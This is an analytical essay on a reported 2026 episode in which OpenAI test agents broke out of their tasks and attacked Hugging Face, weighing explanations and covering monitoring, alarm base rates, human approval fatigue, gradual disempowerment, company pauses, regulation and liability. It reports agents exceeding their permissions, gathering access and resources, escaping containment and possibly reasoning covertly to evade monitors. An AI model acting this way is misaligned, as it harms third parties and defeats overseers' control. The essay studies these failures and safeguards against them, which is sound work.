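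There is also little sign that the agents had lasting goals of their own. The Indian Express suggests that the claim of lost control would be stronger if agents pursued such goals, resisted being stopped, or repeatedly broke through containment controls. OpenAI found one partial exception, in which some agents stopped working on their own problems and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. This resembles the search for power and resources in the misalignment argument, although it lasted only days and ended when the agents stopped running.

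In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), written with Nobel Suhendra, the philosopher Ken Archer argues that such conduct shows the limits of AI's generality. When a plan keeps failing, a person can step back and ask whether it makes sense, whereas a language model continues the story it is already in. This explanation fits the agents that worked for days on impossible problems, but it fits less well with those that read the message board, called the activity unethical and left. Archer could answer that a model that refuses is also continuing a familiar story. Whether he is right makes little difference to control, because a system that can't question a bad plan needs limits as much as one that has bad goals.

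The alignment reading explains why agents at several laboratories went outside their tasks, but it explains much less about why only some of them reached a real victim. That depended on internet access, monitoring and whether staff responded to alerts.

### A normal accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984, after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, that complex systems produce some accidents that even flawless management can't prevent. He called these normal accidents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies the term to the Hugging Face break-in. It treats the event as useful because the damage was small and the agents left messages investigators could read, so institutions can prepare before a criminal attacks deliberately. The essay recommends that governments and companies build their capacity to respond,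 as computer specialists did after the Morris worm of 1988, and warns against banning whole categories of experiment.

This reading accounts well for how many things had to go wrong together. According to Инк, OpenAI's report attributes the episode to an unusual combination of test conditions, a very persistent model and interaction between agents. The episode would probably have been much smaller if the problems had been solvable, the budgets had been smaller or the agents had lacked a shared system for communicating.

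But Perrow's term covers accidents that good management can't prevent, and OpenAI's managers had chances to prevent this one. His theory is also hard to use against bans, because he meant it to show that society might need to redesign or abandon some technologies. The Foundation for American Innovation answers that society can decide to accept the harm from an accident if redesign would be a greater burden. That is reasonable when an accident takes two weeks of a security team's time, but applying it to the next accident requires some assurance that the harm will be about as small.

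Institutions can learn only from accidents they hear about, so the undisclosed cases matter a lot to this reading. There is some evidence of learning inside OpenAI, which took 11 days to notice the July message board but only minutes to notice the agent that got out on 20 September.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle view

On 14 September, Kapoor and Narayanan published an essay that tries to combine the security and safety communities' views. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but disagree that companies need only apply 30-year-old security methods to a new kind of software. They write that security for AI agents, which they call AI control, is "not a solved problem", and that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in new methods.

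They ask for three kinds of investment:

- Research should produce better methods for controlling agents as they become more capable.
- Engineers should turn existing research and known techniques into tools that companies can readily use.
- Companies should change how they are organised, so that people actually use those tools.

The July events show why the last of these matters, since they involved two failures that no scientific discovery would have helped with. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of the agents its own staff used for programming, but not of the agents in the ExploitGym tests. One of its teams had also seen the message board in May, but the people who later had to decide whether testing was safe didn't know about it.

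Their policy proposals follow from this. They want lawmakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. The Indian Express reports that they would extend this liability to agents used only internally, during development and testing. They also want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, which they see as one of the main ways to slow the most advanced development to a safe pace. These measures are fairly mild by the criteria the two authors set out in May, and neither forbids anyone to build a model.

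Kapoor and Narayanan want to identify the particular harms a rogue agent could cause and build defences against each. They say the safety community instead treats rogue agents as catastrophic in themselves, because it assumes an endless list of possible harms. Defending against hacking has become urgent because agents can now hack on their own, and they think more capable agents, including large groups working together, may soon give attackers an advantage over defenders. They aren't certain of this, but they think the evidence is strong enough to justify urgent help for defenders. They want similar investment in defences against biological risks and the risks of military AI.

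They also admit that in their 2025 essay they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking.

The most serious problem with Kapoor and Narayanan's original argument is its misplaced confidence in companies. It relied on firms to keep control of their systems because losing control is bad for business, but the leading AI company then left its monitors off during its riskiest tests. Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that they always expected regulation to correct weak market incentives, and their new proposals would do that. But they were too hopeful about how companies would behave without regulation.

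They think much of the framework has held up, above all the continuity hypothesis that dangerous behaviour appears in weak forms first. They also credit the safety community with keeping up pressure on the companies.

Their middle view explains more of the evidence than any of the others because it allows for both bad security and bad training. Its weakness is that its central judgement is a forecast. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability, given enough investment, but nobody has yet measured either well enough to check.

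### Safeguards or alignment?

Everyone in this debate wants some of both approaches, so the practical dispute is about where to spend additional money. Kapoor and Narayanan would spend it on external safeguards. They argue that companies have neglected control even where the techniques are known, so a little more effort on control should achieve a lot.

OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face breach support the use of monitoring. When the company ran its automatic reviewer on the old transcripts, the reviewer flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI also says its present system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The alignment repairs that Chen and colleagues reported in August also took few resources, but they left most of the sycophancy in place.

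These results call for caution because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident, which made their task easier than detecting an unfamiliar kind of misconduct. METR and Redwood Research didn't check the claim, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. The earlier warnings are better evidence that OpenAI could have prevented the attack, since acting on them would have required no new monitor.

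The two kinds of protection are also less separate than they look in a budget. Part of the hundredfold improvement came from giving the model better instructions, which work only if the model tends to follow instructions. Monitoring written reasoning works only while agents write down what they really intend to do. If the safety community is right that agents will learn to reason covertly, this monitoring, one of the cheapest safeguards, will become less reliable just as companies need it more. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

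Alignment training can also backfire, as OpenAI suspects it did with the email scripts, and external safeguards can still limit the harm when that happens. Kapoor and Narayanan's order of priorities seems right for now, since companies still have easy and effective precautions left to take. It will become less clearly right as companies adopt them.

### Does control still need no breakthrough?

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control of AI required no technical breakthroughs. For agents like those of July 2026, the evidence supports this claim. The necessary steps were to run the monitors, investigate the alerts, and stop testing until someone understood what the agents had been doing. A competent team could have written these steps down in advance, and each already worked somewhere.

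Kapoor and Narayanan now say that controlling more capable agents depends on research that people still have to do. Their claim used to be about existing methods, and it is now partly a prediction about future ones. The research may not require a breakthrough, since most engineering fields improve through steady work on unsolved problems. But nobody can promise that steady work will solve a problem until they know how to solve it.

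The prediction may well be correct. Still, it brings Kapoor and Narayanan closer to researchers such as Dalrymple and Bengio, who also think existing methods won't be enough for much more capable systems. The two groups disagree about how hard it will be to develop the missing methods and whether companies can safely continue AI development in the meantime.

### What would tell the readings apart

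Each reading leads to different expectations about the next few years.

| Reading | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Serious incidents occur mainly at organisations that skip known precautions | Agents escape from operators who had secured and watched them carefully |
| Failure of alignment | Agents with solvable tasks and full safeguards still break rules, resist being stopped or hide their conduct from people | The misconduct ends once developers remove impossible tasks and huge budgets, with no change in training |
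| Normal accident | Each kind of incident becomes rarer across the industry after the first case | The same failures recur, or the damage grows each time |
| Kapoor and Narayanan's middle view | Companies that invest in control go on containing stronger agents | A serious, well-funded effort at control fails against a new model |

The escape of 20 September was an early test of OpenAI's strengthened security. An agent still got out, which is some evidence against the view that ordinary precautions are enough. The monitoring worked, which supports investment in control. But according to California's complaint, nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a severe alert. If this alert counted as severe, the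 delay was an organisational failure.

A description of what an agent did is not enough for outsiders to find out why it misbehaved. METR has called for independent investigators to be able to rerun the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff, the news site The Decoder reports. Investigators could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes, which would help separate the effects of training from those of a badly designed test. In November OpenAI announced a trial that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, Инк reports, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property.

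## Can people supervise systems that outpace them?

Everyone in this dispute relies on human supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to monitor agents and step in when something looks wrong, Drexler and Aguirre want people to make the decisions that matter, and the draft treaty needs inspectors who can tell one computation from another. But people read slowly, get tired and tend to trust a system that is usually right, so these plans depend on how much supervision people can do.

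### Approving every step

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, such as opening files, sending messages and running programs. If a person spent ten seconds approving each one, the company would need nearly 350 people working eight-hour days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an idea of how fast the volume can grow. Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation did less work than its human staff, but by mid-August they did 3.1 workdays for every human one.

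Hiring enough reviewers wouldn't solve the problem, because people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

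Anthropic sells this agent, and it used the result to justify replacing human approval with the automated check by default. The testers were not risking their own code, so they may have been more careless than real users. Neither point easily explains why they did worse later in a session, though this could be because the fastest clickers reached more of the late requests.

People pay more attention when they have something meaningful to judge. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of an agent's requests to run a command, but 39% of the plans it proposes. Most commands are probably harmless, so the low rejection rate is partly appropriate. But a plan also shows what the agent is trying to do, which a single command often doesn't. A company could therefore have people approve plans and use software to check that each action stays within them.

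*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who approves each decision as "in the loop", one who watches and handles exceptions as "on the loop", and one who sets objectives and reviews overall results as "over the loop". People save time as they step back, but they lose some of their power to intervene. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control from oversight, which relies on indirect observation. Someone who only reviews monthly results has oversight, but can't stop a harmful payment that went out three weeks earlier.

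### Ten harmful actions in a million

Now suppose that 10 of the million daily actions are harmful, and that an alarm system catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 168 hours of review a day, or 21 people working eight hours each.

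Nearly all of the alarm's warnings are false, even though it wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless actions. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1, so the alarm raises about 100 false warnings for every harmful action.

| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Hours of review a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 | 168 | 0.9% |
| The alarm catches 99% of harmful actions | 9.9 | 1,000 | 168 | 1% |
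| Reviewers work twice as fast | 9 | 1,000 | 84 | 0.9% |
| The alarm wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 18 | 8% |
| Only 100,000 of the actions can do serious harm | 9 | 100 | 18 | 8% |
| Both of the last two changes | 9 | 10 | 3 | 47% |

Catching more of the harmful actions prevents about one extra harm a day but doesn't reduce the workload. Reducing false alarms helps far more, though it often means missing more real harm. If a stricter threshold cut false alarms tenfold but caught only 60% of harmful actions, four a day would get through instead of one.

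Limiting agents' scope avoids this trade-off. If most agents can only read files or work on copies, their actions don't need an alarm, and the limits may prevent some of the ten harms outright. The drawback is that agents can do less. A second automated check, applied only to the flagged actions, can also help. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, people have to review about 18 cases a day. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first.

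Anthropic's system keeps most false alarms away from people. When the check blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user, and the system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This saves a lot of human attention, but an agent that keeps trying alternatives may try a harmful one that the check misses. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the test, and without that number nobody can fill in a table like the one above for its product.

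Random sampling is a poor way to catch rare harm. Reviewing 1,000 random actions takes about as long as reviewing all the alarms, but finds a harmful action only once every 100 days. Sampling works much better for common faults. If 2% of actions contain a minor error, the same sample finds about 20 of them. Sampling also can't show how many harmful actions the alarm misses, since only about one unflagged action in a million is harmful. To measure that, a company has to plant harmful-looking actions and count how many the alarm and the reviewers catch, as Anthropic did in its study.

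Reviewers can wait until the next morning to check alarms about reversible actions, such as deleting a backed-up file, but the company has to hold a payment abroad until someone has checked it. Reviewing outcomes can also reveal harm that no single action shows. For example, a thousand small payments may each look normal, while the monthly accounts show that they all went to one supplier. That review comes late, so it suits losses the company can recover.

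These figures assume that harmful actions keep the form the alarm's designers expected and that reviewers recognise a real alarm. If reviewers were no better than Anthropic's testers, they would stop about one of the nine. They should do better with ten minutes for each case, but they may not use that time after a hundred false alarms in a row.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did annotation work with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI favourably. An interface that lets reviewers accept a suggestion with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting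 it would therefore encourage them to accept wrong suggestions.

A wrong recommendation can even make an expert perform worse than she would alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists' accuracy fell when they saw an AI's wrong answer, and a 1999 study in which flight crews did less of their own checking when they had automated advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes how to measure the effect by recording a person's own judgment first and then counting how often a wrong output overturns a correct one. It also notes that researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes the bias worse.

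The evidence for automation bias is weaker among professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine relied on online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias tested experts on realistic work, and studies that did find bias under those conditions found much less of it. This is encouraging for hospitals and courts, and another reason not to assume that programmers working on their own code are as careless as Anthropic's testers.

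Expertise doesn't remove every effect of a system's recommendations, however. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), recommendations made people accept claims on weaker evidence. Experts were better than novices at telling correct claims from incorrect ones, but their standard of evidence shifted just as much. Supervisors may therefore do better to look at the evidence before seeing what the system recommends.

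*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research finding that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits. This shows that people don't always defer to a machine, but also that officials can follow a procedure on paper while doing something else in practice.

### When output doubles

Software companies already have a measurable form of supervision, in which a second programmer usually reads each proposed change before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, active developers submitted an average of 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total changes grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while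 the number of reviewers grew by only half.

| Share of changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |
| An AI reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

Based on these figures, the number of changes that no second person looked at rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many changes without comment as before.

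He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults that nobody notices, such as security holes or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The study is good evidence that careful human attention doesn't grow with output, but it doesn't establish that AI reviewers did worse than the people they replaced, or that the company lost control of its software. It also covers a single, enthusiastic company whose staff chose when to start using AI.

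Public code shows a milder version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain much of it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Review rates in this group were already low before coding agents came into use.

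People still guide AI agents through many long tasks. OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and found that people intervened at least once in over half of those its agents completed successfully. An AI classifier made the count, which excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The result shows that agents often couldn't finish such work without help, and that people were paying enough attention to give it.

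The figure is much weaker evidence that people would catch something dangerous. An intervention might be a response to a security breach or just a clearer instruction. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, including any that failed because nobody stepped in. Interventions could become rarer because agents need less help or because people have stopped looking. Outsiders couldn't tell which unless OpenAI published how often supervisors missed a serious error.

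### Losing influence without disobedience

All of this is about catching a system that does something wrong. But Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no system ever disobeyed.

They start from the premise that AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative to people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and even companionship. Organisations that use AI do better than those that don't, so each has a reason to hand more over to it. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As that need shrinks, people lose a source of influence that never needed legal protection. Losing influence in one area also weakens people in others, for example when companies that no longer need many workers use their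 wealth to shape the law.

Suppose a town council that decides on new buildings starts using AI to draft its planning reports, which saves money. The reports are good, so councillors begin to follow their recommendations. The council then lets AI sort the appeals, and doesn't replace its planners when they retire. Ten years later the councillors still vote on every building, but none of them can tell whether a report is sound, and nobody on the staff can write one. An alarm for harmful actions would never have gone off, because each step was reasonable and every system worked as intended.

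*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains why excessive delegation is hard to notice at the scale of humanity. A company's managers can see that they have delegated too much, but humanity has no central authority or agreed goals, so nobody can see the combined effect of millions of sensible local decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck will keep removing it, until people have neither the expertise nor the standing to challenge a decision.

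Systems that only give advice can also be hard to supervise. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an adviser gains influence at the rate its user stops second-guessing it. Developers can test before release whether any single answer does much harm, but not how much a user will trust the system after a thousand answers. This is a problem for the proposal to build tools instead of agents, because a person can have the final say on every decision and still just follow the tool's advice. Margaryan, who insists that AI is a tool, also warns against becoming too dependent on it and on the logic built into it.

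### Can law keep decisions with people?

Critics reply that delegation is ordinary and that law can set its limits. A minister who can't check an engineer's calculations can still hire a second engineer, open an inquiry or dismiss the first. Shareholders, boards and voters would keep similar powers over AI systems. Narayanan's account of programming supports this view, since someone must still decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. Lawmakers have begun to mandate human supervision. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and a California proposal would require human approval before AI acts in critical infrastructure.

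*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, because people are often selfish and incompetent. It also questions the assumption that society couldn't respond to problems as they emerge. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled before it could match human judgment in most fields, organisations would have less reason to keep handing decisions to it.

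The legal reply is weakest where the law requires only that a person be present. An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology argues that these laws require oversight without ensuring that the overseer is capable of it. The 910 testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's study would have satisfied a rule requiring human approval. Chief executives could likewise have authority over decisions without exercising judgment about them. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, interprets an interview with Narayanan as describing chief executives who leave most or all of the big decisions to AI. They would still be accountable, but mainly for having trusted the system.

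The comparison with ministers also depends on having a second engineer to ask. A council whose planners have all retired can ask another AI for a second opinion, but if the same company built both AIs, they may have the same faults. Responding to problems as they emerge requires someone who can still recognise them. Lawmakers were slow to respond to social media even though its users could complain about it every day.

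Permanent disempowerment, however, requires more than dependence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people must lose their influence and also have no realistic way of regaining it. The council could train new planners, though that might take years. The case of the Kentucky judges shows that people sometimes drift away from a system's recommendations after adjusting to them. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect people to lose influence, but there is much less evidence that they could never recover it.

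A law that protected people's ability to supervise AI would both require supervisors and test them. Regulators could plant known errors in the AI's output and publish how many the reviewers catch. They could require a hospital or a council to work without its AI for a week each year. They could also give anyone affected by a decision the right to a hearing before a person who understands it and can overturn it. These rules would cost money and slow organisations down, so they make sense only for decisions that seriously affect people or are hard to reverse. They would be easier to pass while governments still depend on voters who work and pay taxes.

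## Do institutions apply the safeguards they have?

Supervisors, alarms and off switches help only if somebody uses them. *On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face never left OpenAI's own computers, so anyone at OpenAI who had known of the attack could have cut the power as a last resort. Ordinary institutions can keep AI under control only if companies apply the safeguards they have, and courts and regulators step in when companies don't.

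The July failure was foreseeable. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran exercises on a loss of control at an AI laboratory and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) found three conditions in every incident it examined from that summer: testers had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet.

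### Companies that paused

OpenAI did slow down afterwards. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release while it secured its research systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued, as did other research and product work. Still, OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools, Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports.

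A second pause followed the escape of 20 September. Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. Holding back a finished product is better evidence of restraint than delaying an experiment, because customers were waiting for it. But the blogger thezvi was already reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, so the decision seems to have delayed OpenAI by only weeks.

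Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and some of its riskier training for several weeks in August. It later postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next leading model from November to January. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no security incident had caused the delay. If so, this is the clearest case of a company accepting a delay before an accident forced it to.

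These decisions support Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that losing control is bad for business. But each company decided for itself what to stop, for how long and what would count as fixed, so the public has to take a lot on trust. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

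### Promises that companies can rewrite

Anthropic had once gone further than any of these pauses by committing, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is a reasonable rule for one company, because stopping while a less careful rival catches up may make nobody safer. But if every company adopts it, at most one can have a significant lead. In a close race none does, so no company would have to pause when the pressure to hurry is greatest.

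Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main safety document. The new version may well be stricter. But a company that writes its own promises can still loosen them once they hurt its business, and outsiders can do little more than object.

Suppose a six-week pause would cost an AI company $500 million and lower the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would do $100 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $5 billion. On average, the pause would prevent $1 billion of damage but save the company only $50 million, far less than the pause costs, so the company carries on. If courts made it pay for more than half of the damage, pausing would be cheaper than continuing. Pausing might also become cheaper if its rivals had to pause too, because it would lose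 fewer customers and the cost of the pause might fall below $50 million.

Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after it finishes training an advanced model before using that model in research on its successors. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic could adopt the longer period voluntarily, but it would then be the only company waiting that long. Inc. quotes Amodei as saying that only law can ensure that everyone complies.

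Some pressures do favour restraint. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and its staff can object. In an essay that DT Next republished from The New York Times, a former OpenAI safety worker says that more than 1,300 industry employees signed a letter in July asking for an option to manage the pace of development worldwide. His nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, recently graded the leading companies' safety practices and gave none higher than a C-plus.

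### What the law requires

Companies themselves now ask for binding rules. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and checks before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic renewed such calls on 30 November. Congress had several bipartisan bills before it but had passed none by late November, according to *United States*, an overview by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Existing rules come from Europe, American states and commitments the companies have signed.

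| Measure | What it requires | When it binds | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Developers document their models. Those with the most powerful ones also assess serious risks and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's frontier AI transparency act | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | January 2026 | The state's November suit against OpenAI uses older laws |
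| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Not yet possible |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors check each year whether developers comply | Audits from 2028 | No audits yet |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signatories set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Never, because it is voluntary | None |
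| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | OpenAI and Anthropic supply documents on incidents, safeguards and marketing | Demands sent in mid-October 2026 | The agency had announced no violation when it confirmed the inquiry |

Most of these measures make companies describe their safeguards and report failures, but give regulators little power to check whether the safeguards are running. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* asked the computer scientist James Mickens what would help most. He said that many mechanisms already exist and that a key challenge is to ensure that companies use them. The Illinois audits come closest to doing that, but they are more than a year away.

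The EU's enforcement powers are the strongest in the table, because the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model as well as fine it. In December, those powers had been in force for only four months. It is also unclear how far they cover work inside a laboratory, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing.

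*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September and that the Federal Trade Commission confirmed its investigation of AI labs the next day. The Commission's authority covers unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). It can therefore punish a company for misleading customers about safety more easily than it can judge whether a training run is safe. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the Commission's chairman also sits on a White House task force that seems more interested in American leadership in AI than in regulation.

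States have moved faster, and eight of them sued OpenAI in mid-October under consumer protection laws, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on children. The Kansas attorney general said "We are not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Arkansas also wants a court to restrict advanced testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has better safeguards, TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports. If a judge agreed, an ordinary consumer case would have some of the same effects as a law that limits development. The restriction would also meet two of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria for an ordinary measure, because it would follow normal procedure and burden the company accused of the harm.

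California's suit of 16 November over the July attack accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the profits from those practices, and $2,500 for each violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The total fine depends on what the court counts as a violation. Counting each of the 80 or so alleged losses of control would bring it to about $200,000, which OpenAI would hardly notice, while counting a million misled users would bring it to $2.5 billion.

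California had reasons to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit is therefore good evidence that ordinary institutions can confront a powerful industry. It is weaker evidence that they can do so in time, because the attack lasted about two and a half days and the state took four months to file. According to the complaint, when the state demanded records in September, OpenAI sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

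New laws may also be harder to agree on than the companies' general appeals suggest. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal has already divided Anthropic from Google and OpenAI.

### Who pays for what an agent does

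Liability could make companies careful without a regulator approving anything. Suppose a company's AI agent breaks into a supplier's computers and deletes the supplier's records. In an ordinary negligence case, the supplier would have to show that the company owed it reasonable care and failed to take it, and that this failure caused a loss. The loss would be easy to prove, and the argument would be about whether the company took reasonable care. The company might say that nobody in the industry monitors every test, and the supplier might answer that the company already monitored its other agents that way.

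Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the first attempt to use this rule over the July attack. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under the state's law against hacking. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit."

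That law applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access to a computer without permission or causes others to do so. OpenAI learned of the attack only afterwards. The nonprofit argues that the company knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). A court would have to decide whether such general knowledge is enough, or whether someone at OpenAI had to know about this particular break-in. Some of the agents wrote that they lacked permission. Courts often attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, but an agent isn't an employee, and it is unsettled whether the agents' records count as the company's knowledge.

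The nonprofit also has to show that it is entitled to sue, since by its own account nobody hacked it. It relies on California's unfair competition law, which normally requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's founder acted because Hugging Face had indicated it would not. Victims may have good commercial reasons to stay on friendly terms with an AI company, and liability has no effect if nobody brings a case. Public prosecutors can partly fill that gap, as California's has.

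Several companies may share the blame, as when Anthropic blamed an outside firm for its models' break-ins. California's rule stops both the developer and the user from blaming the AI, but it doesn't settle how they should divide the liability.

Another unsettled question is whether a company that follows the safety rules should still pay when something goes wrong. InfoCom reports that Amodei says it should. Otherwise companies would have little reason to do more than the rules require, and rules for a fast-moving technology will often be out of date. But even full liability is limited by what a company can pay. The company in the earlier calculation would pause only if it expected to pay more than $50 billion after an accident, and a company that would go bankrupt first can't expect to pay that much.

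### What the public learned, and when

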